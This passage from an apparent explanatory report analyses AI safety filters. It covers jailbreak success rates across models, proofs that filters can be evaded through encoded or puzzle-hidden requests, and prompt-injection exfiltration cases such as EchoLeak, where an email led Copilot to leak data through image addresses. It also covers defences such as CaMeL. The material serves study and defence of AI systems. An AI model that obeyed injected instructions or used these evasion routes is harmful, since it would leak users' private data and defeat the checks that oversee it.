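| Lenient: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 80 | 20 | About 500 | About 14% |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 95 | 5 | About 5,000 | About 1.9% |
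| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99 | 1 | About 50,000 | About 0.2% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped. Tightening the filter again stops 4 more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or over 11,000 for each. Whether the second change is worthwhile depends on what those 4 requests could lead to. Anthropic accepted more of these false positives when it enlarged the safety margin on Claude Fable 5, a later model.

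Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. False positives can still fall unfairly on some users when the average rate is low. In their tests, refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so chemistry students and teachers are wrongly refused most often by a filter that other users hardly notice. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of model safeguards, pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, so a model cannot do well on both scores by refusing everything.

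The 95% in the example applies to each request, not to each attacker. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated blocks give the company a reason to look at the account, but a single block is weak evidence against a user when 98 of every 100 blocks are mistakes.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

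Anthropic chose the questions, testers and grading rules for most of the results above. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison from FAR.AI, the non-profit run by Gleave. FAR.AI had also tested versions of Anthropic's filter, so the comparison isn't wholly independent. In July 2026, FAR.AI researchers attacked Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

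The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. They tried those that worked on at least half on a larger sample, and those that passed that stage on all 72 requests for the subject. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one subject.

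| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini across the two searches combined. More than three quarters of the tester's combinations worked on Grok, though the tester had not tailored them to any one model.

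The dollar figures cover access to the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of a universal Grok jailbreak for cyberattacks, the lowest for any subject on that model. A second method in the report discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. It puts the same cost at $206, which is higher than its figure for chemical weapons. The four models rank in the same order under both methods. According to the announcement, $58 bought an attack that worked in every subject, but the report found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on Grok 4.5.

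Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable despite scoring zero. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them might work. The $14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of finding one by this search, and another method might be cheaper. Timm and colleagues tested only chat, not agents, and left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be especially effective against well-defended models. FAR.AI also attacked the complete Claude product, including its refusal training, so the result does not measure the classifiers alone.

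Cisco did let attackers adapt over several turns in a test of 15 closed models, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Success rates ranged from about 8% to 88%. Against Claude models, 11% to 16% of these attacks succeeded, compared with low single digits when the attacker had only one try. Cisco tested older models than FAR.AI did, so the results are not directly comparable, but both found large differences between companies. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

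### The weakest available model

If Claude refuses a request, the user can try Grok instead. FAR.AI concludes in its announcement that the security of AI systems as a whole depends greatly on the least protected leading model an attacker can reach.

Open-weight models make this harder to solve. Anthropic can put classifiers around Claude because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a separate filter. The published model includes its refusal training, but the person running it can interfere directly with how it generates an answer. This is practical enough that, for FAR.AI's own test, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of their harmful requests and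 the sample answers from which they built their grading rules.

Claude's filter is still useful, because moving to another model helps an attacker only if that model is good enough for the task. A wrong answer about a nerve agent may be useless or may kill the person who follows it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that a draft rating scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts only what a jailbreak adds to existing models and tools. A filter is therefore most valuable on a model that can do something dangerous that no less protected model can do. F5 (2026), a security vendor, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the newly added models on its own security index. It also reports that open models are catching up with closed ones in capability while the gap in security stays the same, so a better protected model's lead in capability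 may not last long.

FAR.AI's results don't show whether a jailbroken Grok gives instructions as good as a jailbroken Claude would, because Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct.

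## Mathematical results on what a filter can and cannot catch

Testing can reveal holes in a filter but cannot prove there are none. Two groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch everything. One group used the theory of computation, which studies what a program could work out given unlimited time. The other used cryptography, which relies on problems that can be solved in principle but take too long to solve in practice.

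### Predicting what a program will do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about the form of a text from rules about its meaning. Software can enforce a ban on listed slurs by searching for them. A ban on code that deletes a user's files is harder to enforce, because the software has to determine what the code would do when run.

Their first result applies Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953 and concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. The theorem shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

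The proof starts with a simpler question, whether a program will ever stop running. No checker can always answer this correctly, because a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. No filter can always recognise programs that delete files either, because its answers would also settle whether programs stop. Given any program A, a programmer could write a program B that simulates A and deletes a file once A has stopped. B deletes a file only if A stops, so we could tell from the filter's verdict on B whether A stops.

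Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to chat assistants, which write answers of limited length. They cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given text is forbidden. An exact filter would itself be such an algorithm. For an undecidable rule, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. If a filter were wrong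 about only finitely many texts, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected filter would decide the rule.

A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. Such a filter uses a finite list of texts that covers nearly all use, passes the permitted texts on it, and blocks everything else. Nobody could compile this list for a chat assistant, but because it exists, undecidability alone does not force a high error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and an exact filter exists in principle.

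In *Position* (2024), the published version of their paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues summarise their result as showing that judging text by its meaning is undecidable. This summary is broader than their theorem, which is about programs. The meaning of a nerve gas recipe does not depend on a computation that might never stop. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this is not a theorem about persuasion. Undecidability therefore matters mainly for filters that judge code.

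### Reversible rewriting

The second result of Glukhov and colleagues holds even when outputs have a maximum length. Suppose a book club's assistant must not reveal the ending of a mystery novel, but a member sets up a code with it in which "Lunch is at noon" means "The butler did it". The assistant can then reveal the ending in a sentence that looks harmless.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

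- The model can apply any reversible rewriting that a user describes.
- A text counts as forbidden if its recipient can turn it back into a forbidden text.
- The filter sees only the output, and does not know which rewritings the recipient can reverse.

Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length *n*, and let *P* be the set of permitted ones. If a text must be forbidden whenever it could be a reversible rewriting of a forbidden text, then *P* is either empty or the whole of Σⁿ, so the filter must block everything or nothing. Suppose instead that text *a* is permitted and text *b* is forbidden. Some reversible rewriting swaps *a* with *b* and leaves every other text unchanged. Then *a* could be a rewriting of *b*, so it must be forbidden too, which is a contradiction.

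The second assumption is very demanding, because it counts any sentence as forbidden if someone might have a code for it. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits, and so would have to rely on general-purpose codes. The output of such a code often looks odd, which a filter can detect. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the request as well as the answer. A user normally has to explain the code to the model, and such a filter can look for that explanation. This is a good reason for Anthropic's move to an exchange classifier.

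### Harmless pieces that form a forbidden whole

Suppose a family's assistant must not tell Maya about her surprise party. In separate conversations, she asks whether her brother is travelling this weekend, who has booked the village hall for Saturday, and how many people the cake on order will feed. None of the answers mentions a party, but together they reveal it.

Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They write the forbidden text as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where each *e* is a permitted piece and *S* is the structure that combines them. A filter that checks one answer at a time has no access to *S* or the other pieces.

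In the extreme case, a filter permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". Twenty such replies can pick out one item from about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. In principle, a user could get any forbidden text this way, one binary digit at a time, if the model followed the instructions accurately and no filter blocked the requests. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight binary digits per character, would take 24,000 requests. Compressing the text would reduce the number, but the pattern of requests would still be very conspicuous.

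The user must also know how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model that supplies the alphabet has supplied every forbidden text in pieces. But only someone who already knows the text could arrange the letters to produce it. Composition therefore helps an expert who lacks a few parts more than a novice who doesn't know which parts to ask for.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

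Companies usually make filters much smaller than the models they guard, to save time and money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference in size, at least with some models.

Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a number *r*. The solution is *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, the remainder after squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times, and dividing by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver without *p* and *q* has to do the squarings one after another. The maker can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q*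 − 1).

As a small example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, finds a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 directly.

The theorem starts with any source *G* of harmless prompts that are varied enough, and any language model *M* that takes up to about *t* steps per token. If the puzzle is secure, there exist an adversarial source *G′* and a modified model *M′* such that:

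- *M′* answers a prompt from *G′* almost exactly as *M* would answer the harmful request hidden in it.
- *M′* behaves just like *M* on almost all prompts from *G*.
- No filter whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, can tell the two sources apart with more than a small advantage over guessing.

The proof uses the random choices a language model makes between possible next words. Ball and colleagues construct a way of generating text that lets anyone who knows *G* recover the random digits behind those choices. *G′* replaces the random digits with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. A fast filter cannot distinguish these digits from random ones, so it cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from a harmless one. *M′* recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

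Ball and colleagues also prove results for stronger filters, under other assumptions. "Polynomial time" is the usual mathematical definition of a feasible computation. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| What the filter reads | Which filters fail | Secret arrangement needed | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Those much faster than the model | None | The time-lock puzzle is secure |
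| The prompt | All that run in polynomial time | Attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist |
| The prompt | All that run in polynomial time | None, but the model has a public key and keeps the matching private key | Public-key encryption exists |
| The prompt and the answer | All that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | The model itself hides the harm | The time-lock puzzle is secure |

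For the output result in the last row, Ball and colleagues assume an unusual measure of harm, which assigns every answer a degree of harm but which neither the model nor the filter can consult. It represents what eventually happens in the world, so computing it may take far longer than any filter could run. For every model *M* and harm measure *H*, they construct a model *M′* and a measure *H′*. The two measures agree on almost all of *M*'s ordinary answers, but *H′* also counts the answers of *M′* as harmful, although no efficient filter can distinguish them from ordinary ones. They again hide a puzzle in the random digits, but this time only the harm measure solves it.

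Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. People may not recognise the harm until the company carries out the plan. The result is less relevant to a weapons recipe, which a novice can use only if they can read it. They also note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

Hidden requests can still get past a filter that rewrites suspicious prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that if a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a text) would survive a given class of edits, a hidden request can survive them too.

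### How far the cryptographic results reach

The conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) argues that a filter should work on every possible model, because an outside body may have to filter a model without seeing its internals. One counterexample is then enough to rule out a general guarantee, even if nobody would build the model it describes, which searches its prompts for encrypted puzzles and obeys what it finds. The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that Claude or any other existing model has this weakness. The paper also reports experiments in which much simpler disguises got past small filters, so the difference in computing power matters outside the proof too.

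Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the work as showing that any safety system with fewer computing resources than its model will always have vulnerabilities. The main theorem is narrower. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took up to roughly a thousand steps. It would not cover a filter that took 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as the model.

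The results also concern filters outside the model. Gluch told Quanta Magazine that his group had asked whether anyone can align a language model externally without understanding its inner workings, and the magazine reports his answer as a resounding no. The probe in Anthropic's newest filter reads the main model's internal activations, so it is not external in this sense, but that doesn't make it secure. Glukhov and colleagues leave such methods out of their analysis because internal signals are an imperfect guide to whether a text is permissible, and an attacker may be able to fool them.

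### Why an imperfect filter can still be useful

The theorems show that no filter can be perfect, but they don't establish how much effort an attack takes. Most attackers are not cryptographers, and a filter that takes them weeks to bypass may make them give up or turn to another method. How often this happens is an empirical question.

Amer and colleagues give α × σ × λ as the minimum expected loss from one use of a system. Here α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. Suppose, for illustration, that one use in a million is an attack and that each successful attack costs $1 billion. If every attack succeeds, the expected loss is $1,000 per use. A filter that stops 95% of attacks reduces it to $50. The filter is worth having, but $50 per use may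 still be far too much for the company to accept.

Monitoring across requests also weakens the composition argument, because a company that examines a whole account can see pieces that a filter on single answers would miss. Glukhov and colleagues warn that broader checks remain vulnerable to mosaic prompts. An attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or companies, and an innocent student may ask for the same pieces. But spreading requests takes effort, and the attacker could make a mistake with each new account.

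### Proving where data can flow

Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as access control. These methods don't depend on what a text means, so they can sometimes provide a guarantee that no content filter can provide.

The basic guarantee is non-interference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Suppose Alice's files are private and Bob is another user of the same system. The system has non-interference if changing Alice's files never changes anything Bob can see. In symbols, with *s* and *s′* for any two versions of the private data, *p* for everything that Bob may supply or read, and *B* for what Bob sees:

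> For all *s*, *s′* and *p*:  
> *B*(*s*, *p*) = *B*(*s′*, *p*).

If the system makes random choices, the probabilities of Bob's possible results must be equal instead.

The easiest way to achieve this is to keep Alice's files out of the computation that produces Bob's answer. If the software gives the model only Bob's question and the files he may open, the answer depends on *p* alone. In the proof, the model is an unknown function, so the result holds whatever the model does and however Bob words his prompt. Even the malicious model that Ball and colleagues construct could not reveal a file it never received.

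Non-interference is also undecidable for arbitrary programs, since a program could reveal Alice's data only after some other computation stops. But engineers can choose a program simple enough to verify and reject the rest, whereas a content filter has to judge whatever people and models write.

Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. The proof covers a rule against sending email outside the company, but not a rule against sending misleading email, because the monitor would have to judge the meaning of the message.

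The proof about Bob's answer fails if Alice's files were in the model's training data, because they can then influence every answer. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing a model from revealing its training data conflicts with making it useful. They recommend removing private data before training, or letting only people authorised to see the data use a model trained on it. If the proof covers only the text of the answer, information can still leak through differences in response time.

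Strict non-interference is also too restrictive for many useful tasks. If Alice asks an agent to read her calendar and offer Bob a time to meet, the agent has to reveal some of her private information to him. Designers can limit which information an agent sends and where, but deciding whether a free-text reply reveals more than Alice intended again requires judging what the text means. Non-interference also doesn't prevent the model from composing a dangerous answer entirely from public information.

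## EchoLeak: an email that could take private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot send out some of that material just by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' account of the vulnerability.

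Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and disclosed it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia reports that Microsoft said no customers were affected, although outsiders would find this hard to check.

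Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, scoring it 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard industry scale for software flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or High. Both scores reflect an attack that needed no privileges and no action by the victim. Microsoft's separate severity table for AI flaws also reserves its top rating for data theft of this kind.

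### How the data could leave the company

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches the mailbox, documents and chats for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider can email an employee and so put text where the search may find it.

The attack had four stages:

1. The outsider sent an email containing instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injections, but the email read like ordinary advice to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier missed it.
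2. The employee later asked Copilot about a subject that the email appeared to cover, and the search retrieved it. Aim Labs had written about several common workplace subjects to make this more likely.
3. The model read the email alongside the employee's private material and followed the instruction to pick out something sensitive.
4. Copilot's answer included the web address of an image, with the sensitive information inside the address. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the information out.

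Microsoft had two more defences at the last stage. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in some formats. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses for the browser. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, observes that a Microsoft service in effect completed the theft.

"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything in it, though they did have to use Copilot. The attack could reach only the data in the model's context during that conversation, such as the chat history and the files it had just retrieved, so one email would not have copied a whole mailbox.

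Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress how new and dangerous this one was. Microsoft's own score supports the claim that it was dangerous. The claim that it was new is weaker, because Willison (2025) regards EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

### Why there was no forbidden content to catch

The employee asked a work question in a tool their employer had provided. According to Ravia, Aim Labs knew of no change in user behaviour or administrator settings that could have prevented the attack.

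As in Willison's example of the forwarded sales figures, a filter for forbidden subjects would have found nothing to block at any stage. The email appeared to be about office procedures. The employee was allowed to read the files, so a rule against showing them to that employee would have made Copilot useless.

Ravia compares the attack to an older security problem, in which a program with few privileges gets a more privileged one to fetch something for it. The email had no access to the company's files, but Copilot did. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company directs the model to data inside it.

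### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally

Copilot had all three, though the third was an unintended result of how browsers display images. Meta's rule of two, described earlier, also covers agents that can change things. This is useful because an injection can do damage without stealing anything or communicating externally, for example by making an agent delete its owner's files.

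ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, also depended on this combination. The agent could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to find sensitive data and visit a web address that would carry it to the attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

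People can create the same danger by connecting tools that are safe on their own. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do this for tools that a user has combined.

### Why 99% can be a failing grade

Security companies sell detectors that they claim catch 95% or more of prompt injections. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that even 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through.

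If each message succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* messages is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one message in 100 gets past the detector, an attacker who sends 300 messages has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of getting at least one through. Sending 69 messages gives a better than even chance. If the detector let through one message in 10,000, the attacker would need about 30,000 messages to reach 95%, which is not many for someone who sends spam.

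Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker's success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, while the formula predicts about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The large gap at 100 attempts is probably because some test scenarios were easy to attack and almost no attack worked in others.

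An attacker may do better with many targets than with one. Suppose a certain message always works on one assistant in 100 and never on the other 99. Sending it 300 times to one randomly chosen assistant gives a 1% chance of success, but sending it once to each of 300 assistants gives about 95%. If all 300 run the same product, the message may work on all of them or none. EchoLeak was dangerous because one working method threatened every company that used Copilot.

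Fixed tests also understate the danger from attackers who adapt, as the study of 12 published defences described earlier showed.

### How often injections succeed in recent tests

Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. The company's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports more than 272,000 attacks by 464 people on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The accompanying paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors from the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from British and American government institutes.

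In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that showed much larger differences. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same two figures and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These rates come from press reports, as Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) describes the injection benchmark but gives no rates for it.

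The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and fully controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model had the worst injection result, which is somewhat reassuring. Even the best result leaves considerable risk. If real attacks worked as often as those in the benchmark, someone who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 companies would expect to compromise about 23 of them.

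Anthropic's result of no successes in 720 attempts on its coding agent is better still. But 720 independent failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, and these attempts covered only 72 scenarios. Rehberger successfully attacked the same product, but Willison (2026), in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, accepts a reader's point that the agent never followed a malicious instruction, so the attack does not quite contradict Anthropic's result. The agent ran apparently ordinary code, which loaded a harmful file from an archive the agent had downloaded. *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, from The Next Web, reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed.

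### Whether content filters can tolerate the same failure rate

Jailbreakers can retry too, so a 99% success rate isn't necessarily good enough for a content filter. In the Cisco test described earlier, GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% when attackers could continue over several turns, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from about 18% to 73%, Help Net Security reports.

A weapon-maker's need for many answers gives less protection than it first appears to. Suppose a novice needs ten answers, and each attempt to get one has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. With one attempt at each, getting all ten is practically impossible. With 300 attempts at each, the chance of getting any one answer is about 95.1%, so the chance of getting all ten is 0.951¹⁰, or about 60%.

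Those 3,000 attempts, however, pass through the jailbreaker's own account, where the company can notice them and suspend the account. An injected email arrives in someone else's account, and the assistant's operator may not connect it with similar messages to other people. The data thief also knows the attack worked when the data arrive, whereas a novice can't easily tell whether instructions for making a weapon are correct. Neither difference is absolute, since a jailbreaker can open new accounts and an email provider can block a sender.

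A filter's effectiveness also depends on who is trying to get past it. Most people who ask a chat assistant about suicide methods won't try hundreds of times to get around its safeguards, so a filter that catches 99% of these requests could protect nearly all of them. An injection detector can also reduce total harm. If an attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 people, the detector might reduce the number of victims from 10,000 to 100. That is a large benefit, but those 100 people still lose their data without having agreed to any risk.

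The best reason to hold security to a stricter standard is that stricter defences exist. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping database commands separate from the data that visitors enter, so it would be careless to accept a 1% failure rate. There is no comparable method for determining whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, so a filter that works 99% of the time may be the best available.

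### Labelling trusted and untrusted text

The most obvious structural defence is to label all text with its source and train the model to follow the user's instructions while treating web pages and emails only as information. Companies already do this with tags, but models identify a text's source largely by its style, as described earlier.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes, like the one in Anthropic's newest filter, to measure which source a model attributes a passage to. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output. In four open-weight models, the messages still scored an average of 76% to 88% as user text. The score for tool output never rose above 20%.

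This confusion predicted whether attacks would work. The researchers tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a private file while it was summarising a web page. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command looked least like user text to the model, and 70% when it looked most like user text.

Labels therefore make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, so a newly worded one may get through. They ran the probes only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate sources better.

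### Planning before reading

A more reliable approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and to limit what can happen when it does. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by labels, such as "summary 1", without receiving their contents.

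Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An instruction hidden there could make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model would send the document to the attacker without having read the instruction.

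DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes the gap by tracking where each piece of information came from. Willison gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
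3. The software that runs the program records that the address came from an untrusted email.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a written policy. If the address is one that the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

An injection can still corrupt the address, but it can't add a step to the program or bypass the policy check. This is a practical approach similar to non-interference. It controls where untrusted data can have an effect, however persuasive the text is. The quarantined model can also be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the company that supplies the privileged model doesn't need to see the private emails.

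CaMeL has considerable drawbacks. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Users who see too many approval requests may start to accept everything, much as most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. CaMeL also has trouble when the task itself is in the untrusted text. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* points out that if a user says "do whatever my accountant's email asks", the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. DeepMind's researchers themselves say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

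*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs, including the two above. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison quotes the paper's general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can no longer do | Cost in usefulness |
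|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Reach the model through a tool's results | The model can't act on anything it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside text | Add a new step | The agent can't change course, and an injection can still alter the contents of a step |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a narrow result, such as yes or no | Spread from one document to the others | Anything that doesn't fit the narrow result is lost |
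| Dual model | One model controls the tools and another reads untrusted text | Give orders to the model with the tools | The planning model can't reason about what the text says, and an injection can still corrupt a value such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and in CaMeL the software also tracks the data | In CaMeL, send data where the policy forbids it | Somebody must write policies, and users must approve exceptions |
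| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Carry an instruction from the request into the answer | The answer may miss details of the request |

A fixed plan alone would probably not have stopped EchoLeak. The employee wanted Copilot to search the company's files and write an answer, and the attack needed no other step because the leak was inside the answer. CaMeL's tracking could have stopped it, but only if the designers had treated displaying an outside image as a way of sending data.

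### Closing the way out

Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an assistant much less useful, but it is hard to find every route out. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, described earlier, used a tool that could only read pages. *The Read-Only Lie*, by dyb, points out that this was enough because the address of each link Claude followed gave away one letter. Each choice among 26 links conveys about 4.7 bits to whoever runs the site, so 20 choices are enough for a 20-letter name.

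Anthropic said it had already found the problem, so it did not pay Paul a bounty. It had warned developers about the general risk when it released a version of the tool in September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes its recommendation to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive information.

Lists of approved websites have failed repeatedly, for much the same reason as in EchoLeak. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, which could load images from a Google domain. An attacker could use that domain to submit the contents of dozens of private emails to their own Google Form. That month, researchers also found that Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own file-upload service, so an injection could send a user's files to an attacker's account there. Both companies approved websites based on who owned them,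 but attackers could still collect data through those sites.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. It removes some useful functions, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at higher risk. Prompt injections can still affect what ChatGPT writes.

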